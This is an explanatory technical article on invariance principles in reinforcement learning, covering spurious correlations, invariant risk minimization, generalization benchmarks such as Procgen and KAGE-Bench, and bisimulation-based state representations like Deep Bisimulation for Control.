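# Invariance principles for reinforcement learning policies and state representations

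## What does invariance mean for an agent that learns by reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Engineers have used it to train programs that play video games and control robots, and more recently to train language models that call tools such as web search. The agent learns only from the situations it meets in training. Some features of those situations, which researchers call spurious, may accompany reward without causing it. The agent can come to depend on a spurious feature, and its behaviour then fails when that feature no longer accompanies reward.

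Invariance principles are one family of remedies. The designer trains the agent in several versions of the task, called environments, and keeps only those predictors or policies whose relation to reward, to the dynamics or to the best action is the same in all of them. Formally, the environments form a contextual MDP, a family of tasks indexed by a context that stays fixed within an episode. A relation that holds across all the training environments is more likely to hold in a new one than a relation that varies between them. The idea comes from statistics, where the aim is to predict a quantity, so it must be adapted for an agent that acts.

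### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, and the agent's task is to find a policy that makes the expected return as large as possible. Two value functions describe how well a policy does, here in the notation of da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*:

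$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

Many algorithms train both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates value. Subtracting the critic's baseline, $V$, from an action's value, $Q$, gives the advantage, $A=Q-V$, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average from that state. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method of this type. PPO alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and making actions with positive advantage more probable. To keep each change small, it maximizes the average of $\min(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A)$, where $r$ is the ratio of an action's new probability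 to its old one; this is the form given in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Once $r$ has moved more than $\epsilon$ from 1 in the direction that increases $rA$, moving it further does not increase the objective.

### What the agent sees and what is there

An agent that plays from a screen or a camera receives an observation, which mixes information about the hidden state with much else. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, write the observation in level $\theta$ as $h(f(s),g_\theta(s))$. The part $f(s)$ looks the same in every level and contains what matters, such as the positions of the avatar and the monsters. The part $g_\theta(s)$, such as the background texture, varies by level and adds nothing of general use. They define observational overfitting as reliance on properties of the observation that are irrelevant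 to the underlying dynamics.

The motivating case is the game Sonic the Hedgehog, with 47 training levels, 11 unseen test levels and a reward for moving forward. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. These maps are weak evidence on their own, but agents that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. Removing this information by covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training produced a modest gain of roughly a tenth in mean test reward, from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another (the standard deviation between runs was about 40).

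A linear example shows why training reward cannot prevent this. Suppose the observation contains two copies of the state, one encoded the same way in every level and the other encoded differently in each level. A policy can put weight $\alpha$ on the shared encoding and $1-\alpha$ on the level-specific one. In a single training level, every $\alpha$ produces the same actions and reward, but only $\alpha=1$ carries over to the next level. Song and colleagues show that in a one-step version of this problem, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot remove the unwanted level-specific component.

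Agents can learn a similar shortcut in the Atari game Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good stand-in for the ball's height. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* how agents learn to use it and play worse when the opponent is hidden or moves differently. Saliency maps had not exposed the shortcut, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of sound play. Across 17 Atari games, every type of agent that Blüml and colleagues tested performed worse on a set of altered versions, most of which were simpler than the originals. Such a drop does not by itself identify a shortcut, since an altered screen may merely be unfamiliar. Pong provides stronger evidence because the alteration breaks one known link, between the height of the opponent's paddle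 and the height of the ball.

### Predictors that hold across environments

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that the distribution of a target variable, given all its direct causes, stays the same when someone intervenes on any variable other than the target. Their method, invariant causal prediction, uses this invariance to look for the causes. It tests whether each subset of the candidate variables predicts the target in the same way in every environment, and keeps the variables common to all the subsets that pass.

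Testing subsets makes sense for variables that someone has already measured and named, and much less for pixels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore learn a representation $\Phi$ of the input, subject to the constraint that one and the same predictor $w$ on top of it is optimal in every training environment $e$:

$$w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{for all } e,$$

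where $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. Among the representations that satisfy this, the method looks for the one with the lowest total error. If 80% of the cows in one set of photographs stand on grass and 90% in another, the link between grass and cows has moved, and a predictor that meets the constraint has to go by the shape of the animal.

### Two doors and a light

In an invented example, an agent picks one of two doors and earns a reward of 1 if a coin is behind it. The coin is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent has two clues. A noisy view of the coin indicates the correct door 80% of the time in every environment. A light marks the correct door 95% of the time in environment A, 75% in environment B and 10% at test. The two clues' errors are independent.

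Suppose the agent trains on pooled data, half from A and half from B. The light is then right 85% of the time. The choice of clue matters only when the two disagree, and then either the light is right and the view wrong (probability 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17) or the view is right and the light wrong (0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12). Following the light is correct more often, so the policy with the highest training return follows the light and ignores the coin view.

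| Policy | A | B | Training average | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the light | 95% | 75% | 85% | 10% |
| Follow the coin view | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Even with unlimited experience of A and B, the agent would settle on the same rule, but keeping the environments separate does help. A predictor that uses only the light should expect a reward of 0.95 from the marked door in A and 0.75 in B, so no single prediction is correct in both. A predictor that uses both clues also fails, because when they disagree the light is right 83% of the time in A and 43% in B. With the coin view alone, the expected reward is 0.80 in both environments. Invariance therefore lowers expected reward by 0.05 in training and raises it by 0.70 at test.

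A predictor that uses neither clue also passes, with 0.50 everywhere, which is why invariant risk minimization requires low error as well as invariance. Invariant causal prediction would select no variable here, because the empty set is among the sets that pass. The coin view is an effect of where the coin lies, not a cause, and it passes only because its error rate and how often the coin lies behind each door are the same in A and B. If the coin lay behind the left door half the time in A and 90% of the time in B, a view pointing left would be right 80% of the time in A and 97% in B, and the coin view would fail too.

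Arjovsky and colleagues tested nearly this situation with images. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% at test, while shape matched the label 75% of the time throughout. Ordinary training on the pooled images reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. Invariant risk minimization reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test. A network given only grey images scored 73.0% at test, so invariant risk minimization recovered most of the accuracy available from shape alone. However, the problem had only one spurious feature, and its strength clearly differed between the training environments.

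The door example also depends on the coin being hidden from the agent. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) study one-step decisions like this one, called contextual bandits, in *Invariant Policy Learning*. They argue that a policy's invariance matters only when there are unobserved variables. An agent that saw the coin would choose correctly everywhere, and the light would give it no further useful information.

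### Reward, best action or output

The test that rejected the light compared predicted reward. In a task with many steps, the dynamics should be invariant too. Given the current representation and an action, the distribution of the reward and next representation should be the same in every environment. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) applies this requirement to environments that share hidden states, dynamics and rewards but produce different observations (block MDPs).

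Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, propose a weaker condition. They seek a representation on which a single policy is optimal in every training environment, even if the rewards differ. In one of their examples, a grid world, the agent must fetch a key to open a door, and the keys are red or green in training but, for instance, grey at test. This condition doesn't require a model of the dynamics, but it admits more representations, including the light in the two-door example. An agent that sees only the light does best by following it in both A and B. Because the light also earns more in training than the coin view does, an objective that maximizes return under this constraint selects it. The light would fail the condition only if it were wrong more than half the time in some training environment.

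A designer can also change the input directly and require the output to stay the same. In the notation of Song and colleagues, the policy's action should not change when $\theta$ changes and $s$ does not. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this comparison as a measurement in *Spurious Tool Use*. They used reinforcement learning to train a language-model agent on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems. The factual questions carried a tag that looked like a web index number. They then gave the agent school mathematics problems with and without the tag. It called web search on 40.1% of the tagged problems and 0.9% of the same problems untagged. Accuracy barely changed (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without), so a check on final answers would not have revealed the extra searches.

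Comparing inputs requires somebody to know beforehand that the tag, the colour or the background is irrelevant. Arjovsky and colleagues likewise distinguish between methods that enforce known invariances, for instance by altering training images, and methods that try to discover unknown ones from differences between environments.

A policy that fails any of these tests may still act coherently. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes a robot policy whose training paired each task with one camera angle. When the angles were swapped, the policy never completed the commanded task and often carried out the task that had been paired with the new angle instead. Competent pursuit of the wrong objective in a new environment is known as goal misgeneralization.

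### When actions have consequences

The two-door agent acts only once. When an agent takes a sequence of actions, a feature can also matter because it affects later rewards. Zhang and colleagues give the example of CartPole, a benchmark in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The position of the cart and the angle of the pole are enough to predict the immediate reward, but the return also depends on the velocities of the cart and pole, which determine where they will be next. Keeping only the direct causes of reward would discard the velocities, so the representation must also include the causes of those causes.

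The other complication is that the agent's own behaviour selects its data. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call the result policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In their Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of that colour at the far end. Once it has learned a separate route for each colour, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because its location reveals which one it saw. Formally, the reward at a location in the agent's own experience differs from the reward it would get if it were placed there regardless of its history: $R^\pi(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$. At the green goal, the first is always +1, while the second may be +1 or −1. When the researchers added ice that pushed agents trained with PPO from one route to the other, the agents could no longer pick the correct goal, even though the new paths were also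 possible in the original maze.

Suau and colleagues point out that the Sonic timer is another example, since it tracks progress through a level only if the agent plays the level the same way each time. Comparing environments does not automatically reveal that such a link depends on the agent's behavior. If the agent walks its two routes in every training environment, location predicts reward equally well in all of them, and the relation will appear invariant in a test on the agent's own data.

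Broader experience helps. PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done. DQN, an algorithm that learns action values from a store of past experience, kept choosing correctly on the ice when the store held 100,000 steps from many earlier policies, but stopped doing so when the store held only the latest 10,000. Replacing 20% of the actions with random ones fixed PPO's failure in this maze but not in another, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

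Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, finds a partial remedy in the advantage function. With a representation $\Phi$, the advantage of a state and action equals

$$\big(1-P^\pi(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q^\pi(s,a)-\tilde Q\big),$$

where $\tilde Q$ is the average value of the other state-action pairs that share the same representation. The first factor shrinks the updates for situations the agent meets constantly and leaves rare ones with relatively more weight. In three small environments, agents trained on raw $Q$-values failed away from their usual paths and agents trained on advantages did not. PPO already uses advantages, however, and it failed in the earlier mazes; Suau reports that batch size and the way an implementation normalizes the advantages can change what the agent's representation retains.

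## How is generalization to unseen environments measured?

The ice in the Frozen T-Maze and the altered screens in Pong each broke a link that researchers already suspected. Benchmarks apply such tests to many environments under fixed rules so researchers can compare methods. These benchmarks differ in what changes between training and test, and in how much of that change the experimenter controls.

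### Training contexts and test contexts

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out a common framework for these tests. In slightly simplified notation, a contextual MDP is

$$\mathcal M=(S,A,O,C,P,R,\phi,p_0,p),$$

where $S$, $A$ and $O$ are the sets of hidden states, actions and observations, and $C$ is the set of contexts. Each episode has one context $c$, drawn from the distribution $p(c)$. The context can affect the starting state through $p_0(s|c)$, the dynamics through $P(s'|s,a,c)$, the reward $R(s,a,c)$ and the observation $\phi(s,c)$. In a game with generated levels, $c$ is the random seed. In a robot simulator it may be a list of numbers such as friction and gravity. The agent may or may not observe it.

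The experimenter chooses a training set $C_{\text{train}}$ and a test set $C_{\text{test}}$. If $J(\pi,C')$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ over the contexts in $C'$, the aim is a high $J(\pi,C_{\text{test}})$ after training in $C_{\text{train}}$ alone. The generalization gap is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=J(\pi,C_{\text{train}})-J(\pi,C_{\text{test}}).$$

The test is zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no training in the test contexts and no data from them beforehand, though a policy with memory may adapt to what it observes within an episode. A poor policy can have a small gap between training and test return, and an agent that acts at random usually has a gap near zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods mainly by test return, with the gap as a supplement.

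### How far the test departs from training

In the simplest design, training and test contexts come from the same distribution, and the test shows whether the agent has learned more than the particular contexts it trained on. Experimenters who can set each factor directly can also control how the test contexts differ from the training ones. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, training varies either friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. Testing with friction 0.7 and gravity 1 is then interpolation, because it lies within the training range. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 combines values the agent has only seen separately. Friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5 is extrapolation.

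Invariance methods are expected to extrapolate only along the factors that the representation discards. In the coloured-digit experiment of Arjovsky and colleagues, the link between colour and label at test was far outside its training range, but this does not affect a predictor that ignores colour. Factors that the representation keeps can still cause errors when they leave the training range. An agent that balances a pole using its angle and velocity still has to extrapolate in the ordinary way if the pole moves faster than it did in training. Methods built on block MDPs also offer no guarantees for new dynamics or rewards. Even a new background can cause errors, because an encoder that gives the same output for three training backgrounds may give a different one for a fourth.

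Test contexts also differ in whether the agent could have reached them during training. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state reachable if some sequence of actions can lead there from a training start. They trained DQN agents from 40 starting states in a grid of four rooms. They created reachable test starts by moving or turning the agent, and unreachable ones by changing the doorways. Agents that explored for longer had about the same training return as the others but did better on both test sets. A poor test score can therefore reflect narrow experience as well as a poor choice of features, much as in the mazes of Suau and colleagues.

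### Procgen and the argument over random levels

Procgen is a set of 16 small video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built to measure generalization. A program generates each level from a random seed, which determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. The experimenter controls the seed and a general difficulty setting, but not the individual factors. In the hard setting, agents train on 500 levels for 200 million steps; in the easy setting, they train on 200 levels for 25 million. Testing uses the full distribution of levels. To average over games with different scoring, Cobbe and colleagues normalize each return as

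$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},$$

with fixed constants for each game that roughly bound the possible returns.

Later work does not always follow these rules. *Impoola* (2025) gives the hard setting as 1,000 levels and 100 million steps, so scores labelled "hard" may come from different amounts of training. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) keeps the 200 easy training levels but excludes them from the test, which should matter little when the supply of levels is nearly endless.

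Researchers generate levels because people cannot design enough of them by hand. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as in many older games. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

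Kirk and colleagues accept that random generation is often the only good way to produce a wide variety of situations, but they object to benchmarks that offer nothing else. If a seed is the only input, the experimenter can vary the number of training levels but cannot test generalization along one chosen factor without labelling the levels or taking the generator apart. A single score then mixes interpolation, extrapolation and new combinations of factors. Kirk and colleagues recommend generating some parts of an environment at random and leaving others under direct control.

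Their objection matters especially for research on invariance. Procgen's training and test levels come from the same distribution, so if a cue accompanies reward in every level the program can generate, an agent can rely on it without scoring lower at test. Procgen is therefore a poor test of whether an agent relies on a cue that all levels share, though it is a good test of whether the agent has memorized its training levels. In CoinRun, one of the 16 games, researchers had to modify the levels to find out whether agents were seeking the coin or the place where it usually lay.

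Recent Procgen results often cover only some of the games. Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues compared ten methods on five games in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and none performed best on all five.

### Colours, backgrounds and cameras

Several benchmarks alter the appearance of the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk. The DMControl Generalization Benchmark, introduced in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020), trains agents in one fixed scene. Two of its four test sets randomize the colours of the background, floor and body, and the other two replace the background with natural video.

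*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) lets experimenters set the difficulty of colour, background and camera distractions separately, without changing the physics. For the camera, a setting $\beta$ between 0 and 1 allows angles of up to $\pi\beta/2$ and distances from $1-0.5\beta$ to $1+1.5\beta$ times the original. The best methods of the time, trained without distractions, lost half their score at a camera setting of 0.2 or a colour setting of 0.6. Blending less than 10% of a video into the background had the same effect. Combining distractions lowered scores more than the product of their separate effects would predict.

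*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach to walking, robot arms, robot hands, driving and indoor navigation. The experimenter can change appearance, lighting, camera view, the structure of the scene or the robot's body. The last two can change the task as well as the image, so a block MDP does not describe them. None of the eight algorithms tested was best throughout, and all did poorly on new road structures and new robot bodies.

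Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, report scores for nine methods under the RL-ViGen protocol, with seven types of visual distraction. Their method, VIGOR, had the highest mean return on both the six Control Suite tasks (777.6) and the four robot-arm tasks (131.8). The runner-up scored 752.0 and 91.8, and the weakest method scored 599.1 and 40.2. Excluding the top and bottom quarters of results lowered VIGOR's robot-arm mean to 58.7, so a minority of good results accounts for much of the full mean. Unseen camera rotations remained difficult.

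All nine methods trained in scenes without the test distractions. An agent that sees only one version of a scene has no environments to compare, so these scores provide little evidence about methods that discover invariances by comparing environments.

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, isolate the cause of a failure more precisely. Their benchmark is a simple running and jumping game with 34 pairs of training and test scenes. Within each pair, one visual setting changes while the dynamics and reward stay the same. They trained an ordinary PPO agent on each pair and obtained these averages:

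| What changed | Success in training scene | Success in test scene | Loss of distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's appearance | 76% | 60% | 2% |
| Distracting figures | 81% | 56% | 4% |
| Background | 90% | 42% | 30% |
| Colour of the layout | 86% | 32% | 4% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% | 21% |
| Image filters, such as hue or noise | 83% | 11% | 12% |

The figures are somewhat flattering, because Cherepanov and colleagues took the best value that each measure reached at any point in training.

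The background tests also show that more varied training can greatly improve generalization without any invariance method. An agent trained on black backgrounds lost 98.9% of its success rate when the backgrounds were purple, lime and indigo. An agent trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost 18.8% on the same test. A fair test of an invariance method therefore has to compare it with ordinary training on the same environments.

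### Gravity, friction and motors

Other benchmarks keep the visuals the same and change the physics. *CARL* (2021) introduced a library that lets experimenters set physical parameters directly. For a simulated two-legged walker, vertical gravity can range from −20 to −0.01 around a default of −10, and motor torque from 0 to 200 around a default of 80. *Contextualize Me* (2022) points out that some settings can make a task impossible. If gravity is reversed, the body flies upward and can never reach its goal, so we would learn nothing about the agent from a low score.

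*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses CARL to test interpolation and extrapolation separately. Its walker trains with motor strength between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal, and the extrapolation test uses values from 0.1 to 0.5 and from 1.5 to 2.0. In a ball-in-cup task, all methods scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on interpolation, so only the harder tests could distinguish them. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) also reports separate returns for training contexts, test contexts within the set ranges and test contexts outside them.

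When environments differ in their physical parameters, the right action can differ too. A walker with weak motors, for example, needs different actions from one with strong motors. The rule that links the parameters to the right action can stay the same, but an agent that cannot observe the parameters has to infer them from what happens. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) measures this ability in a model that predicts the next state. The model was trained on single mechanisms and tested on unseen pairs of them. Its accuracy rose from 31.6% with no examples from the new environment to 69.3% with 256, without any change to its weights. The test measures prediction rather than return, and the examples make it easier than a strictly zero-shot test.

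### What a return score leaves out

A return is hard to interpret without knowing what random play would earn. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) compared random play with PPO agents trained for only 8 million steps on eight Procgen games. In Heist, the agents scored 2.88 on unseen levels and random play scored 3.15, a difference within the noise. Normalized scores can hide such a result because zero on the usual scale does not correspond to random play, which has a normalized score of −0.34 in CoinRun.

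The score also depends on whether the agent samples actions from the policy's probabilities or always takes the most probable action. In the game Miner, sampling scored 5.93 on unseen levels, while taking the most probable action from the same trained networks scored 0.60, about half the 1.17 scored by random play. In Fruitbot, sampling scored lower. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes its top choice can score below chance because it may repeat a failing sequence that random play would eventually escape. A score below chance therefore does not necessarily show that the agent is pursuing something else, although in the two-door example the agent does fall below chance because it consistently follows the light.

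Additional measures help describe a failure. When Cherepanov and colleagues changed the colour of the layout, the agent still covered 96% of its former distance, but its success rate fell from 86% to 32%. Success rates can also mislead. A policy that only held down "right" and "jump" finished the course 59% of the time, though its return was far lower than that of the trained agents.

None of these measures identifies the goal that an agent pursues. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that, for a policy that reacts only to the current image, a change of appearance $\xi$ is equivalent to a change of policy in the same hidden task:

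$$\pi_\xi(a|s)=\int \pi(a|o)\,O_\xi(do|s),\qquad J(\pi;\mathcal M_\xi)=J(\pi_\xi;\mathcal M),$$

where $O_\xi(\cdot|s)$ is the distribution of images that state $s$ produces. The new policy $\pi_\xi$ may be a jumble of unsuitable actions, or it may be a competent policy for a different objective. Both can have the same return.

Suppose two agents play 100 levels and each collects the coin in 30. The first gets stuck at an obstacle in the other 70. The second runs to the far end of every level and touches the coin only when it lies on the way. Their scores are identical, but the first agent reaches the far end in at most 30 levels and the second in all 100. To discover this difference, the experimenter has to suspect in advance that the far end is the proxy goal, count how often each agent reaches it, and include levels where the coin is somewhere else.

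## Which details of an observation can an agent safely discard?

Several benchmarks change details that should not matter to the task, such as the background or the colour of the floor. If an agent's encoder discards those details, changes in them cannot affect its actions. But Echchahed and Castro (2025) explain in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a representation with too much information slows learning, and one with too little keeps the agent from reaching the best policy. A method that learns representations therefore needs a criterion for deciding which details are relevant.

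### States that behave alike

State abstraction means treating several states as one. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on block MDPs, give the example of a dishwashing robot. New wallpaper changes the images the robot receives but not the task. An abstraction can therefore group observations by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, regardless of how the walls look.

Bisimulation makes this idea exact. A relation between states is a bisimulation relation if any two states $s_i$ and $s_j$ that it treats as equivalent satisfy two conditions, for every action $a$ and every group $G$ of equivalent states:

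$$R(s_i,a)=R(s_j,a),\qquad P(G|s_i,a)=P(G|s_j,a).$$

Here $P(G|s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is in $G$. Equivalent states must give the same immediate reward and lead to each group with the same probability, but they need not lead to the same individual states. For example, washing a plate in a blue kitchen leads to a different state than washing one in a yellow kitchen, but both resulting states have a clean plate and belong to the same group.

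Many groupings satisfy this definition, including the one that puts each state in its own group and so discards nothing. The useful grouping is the coarsest, which merges as many states as the conditions allow. An agent can plan with its groups instead of the original states without losing return, as Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*. Methods that select causal variables look for the same kind of grouping, called a model-irrelevance abstraction.

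### From groups to distances

Exact equality is too strict in practice, since a difference of one millionth in reward is enough to separate two states. A bisimulation metric instead measures how differently two states behave. With a constant $c$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$d(s_i,s_j)=\max_a\Big[(1-c)\,|R(s_i,a)-R(s_j,a)|+c\,W_1\big(P(\cdot|s_i,a),P(\cdot|s_j,a);d\big)\Big].$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Since $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, one can compute it by starting with zero for every pair of states and applying the formula repeatedly until the values converge.

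To see the effect of the second term, suppose the robot has one action, washing, and $c=0.9$. Washing a dirty pan earns a reward of 1 and leaves it clean. Washing a clean pan earns 0 and leaves it clean. Washing a burnt pan earns 0 and leaves it dirty. The distance between the dirty pan and the clean one is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The burnt pan and the clean one earn the same reward now, but the distance between them is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 because their next states differ. The distance between two dirty pans in front of different wallpaper is 0.

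### How Deep Bisimulation for Control trains an encoder

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned this metric into a training method for images, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). An encoder $\phi$ converts a short stack of camera frames into a vector $z$ of 50 numbers. The aim is for the distance between two vectors, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, to equal the bisimulation distance between the two states. Training repeats five steps:

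1. The agent encodes what it sees, acts, and stores the observation, action, reward and next observation.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored steps and shuffles a copy, which gives each step $i$ a random partner $j$.
3. It improves the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard actor-critic algorithm. The critic's errors also adjust the encoder.
4. It adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss $J(\phi)$ below.
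5. It trains a dynamics model $\hat P$ to predict the next encoding from the current encoding and action.

The encoder's loss for a pair of steps is

$$J(\phi)=\Big(\|z_i-z_j\|_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot|\bar z_i,a_i),\hat P(\cdot|\bar z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2.$$

If two observations differ only in their backgrounds, the same action should bring the same reward and the same predicted next encoding, so the loss pulls their vectors together. A difference in reward pushes the vectors apart. The bars mark copies that the update treats as fixed, so that the encoder moves towards the target without moving the target. DBC uses the variant $W_2$ because it is easy to compute for the normal distributions that the dynamics model outputs. The square of $W_2$ is the squared distance between the two means plus the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two covariance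 matrices' square roots.

The definition takes the maximum over all actions, which is impractical with images, but DBC's loss compares only actions that the agent took. A difference between two states doesn't affect this "on-policy" metric if the difference appears only under actions that the agent never tries.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues also show that if an abstraction merges states within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other, optimal values change by at most $2\epsilon/((1-\gamma)(1-c))$. With $\gamma=c=0.99$, this bound is 20,000$\epsilon$. Values cannot exceed 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.005.

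### Results with distracting backgrounds

The main experiments used nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, each with the plain original background, coloured circles moving like gas particles, or natural video. On plain backgrounds, a method that learns by reconstructing images generally did best. DBC performed about as well with the circles as without them, while the other methods began to decline. With video, DBC clearly outperformed the others. An agent trained with circles also coped with video without further training.

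In a driving simulator, the agent had to drive along a highway with 20 other vehicles, using a 300-degree view from five cameras. After 100,000 training steps, DBC covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 metres for SAC without a separate representation loss. DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict the reward and the encoder's own next output, covered 107 metres but had milder crashes than DBC (an intensity of 1,958 against 2,673).

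Later comparisons have been much less favourable. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, tested five metric-based methods and two baselines in 370 combinations of task and noise, and DBC was consistently the worst. The baselines, SAC and DeepMDP, use no metric and did well. Greyscale video, the usual test in this line of work, was barely harder for these two than a plain background.

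Luo and colleagues also measured directly how well each encoder ignored noise. Let Pos be the average distance between encodings of the same state with different noise, and Neg the average distance between encodings of randomly chosen observations. Their denoising factor is

$$\frac{\text{Neg}-\text{Pos}}{\text{Neg}+\text{Pos}},$$

which equals 1 for a perfect encoder. An encoder that learned from the metric loss alone filtered out some noise, but less than one that learned to predict its own next output. Normalizing the encoder's output often mattered more than the metric. In one finger-turning task it raised DeepMDP's return from 327 to 955 and left DBC's at about 200. Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, had already found that a simple baseline without any metric could learn useful representations despite distracting backgrounds.

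### Why the metric can collapse or explode

*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) explains two of DBC's failures. When reward is sparse, an agent may store thousands of steps before it earns any. All the reward differences in the loss are then zero, so an encoder can reach zero loss by giving every observation the same vector. For deterministic transitions, the average on-policy distance is proportional to the average difference in reward. The collapse to a single vector can perpetuate itself, because a policy that cannot tell states apart is less likely to find the reward that would separate them.

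The opposite failure is an explosion, in which the encoder's targets grow with each round of training. The targets depend on the dynamics model's predictions, so this happens if the model predicts encodings that are further apart than the real ones.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong limited the length of the vectors to keep them from growing without bound. To prevent collapse, they gave the agent an extra reward for reaching states that its dynamics model predicted badly, and they trained the encoder to predict actions. They tested the modified method on a pole-balancing task that rewarded only 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC failed at this task even without distractors. SAC succeeded without them but failed when noise was added to the observations, while the modified method succeeded even with the noise.

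Even with plentiful reward, an on-policy metric may keep irrelevant details. Luo and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the policy is optimal. Suppose two actions are equally good in the long run but yield reward at different times, and the agent chooses between them according to the background. Two states that differ only in background then produce different rewards, so the metric separates them.

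These problems come from DBC's approximations more than from bisimulation itself. Freed and colleagues' method, VIBES, does not use distances. It trains an encoder whose output must predict the reward, and must predict the next encoding as well as a second network that sees the agent's full history. On six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, with unseen background videos, VIBES had a mean return of 701, against 68 for DBC and 277 for DreamerV3, an agent that learns by reconstructing images. The same VIBES network scored 417 when trained with a reconstruction loss instead. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their objective does not itself remove distractors, since an encoder that kept everything would satisfy it. The encoder discards details because its output has limited capacity.

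### Other criteria for relevance

An encoder trained to reconstruct an image keeps details whether or not they matter to the task. Freed and colleagues observe that in a street scene, the leaves on a tree count as much as the traffic lights. They tested this with a robot arm lifting a cube in front of 88 different indoor scenes. For each image, they found the five others with the most similar encodings. In DreamerV3, 41% of these shared the image's background, compared with 8% in VIBES and about 1% expected by chance. DreamerV3 still earned at least as much reward as VIBES, but it used three times as many parameters. A much smaller DreamerV3 did worse, so irrelevant detail seems to hurt mainly when capacity is limited.

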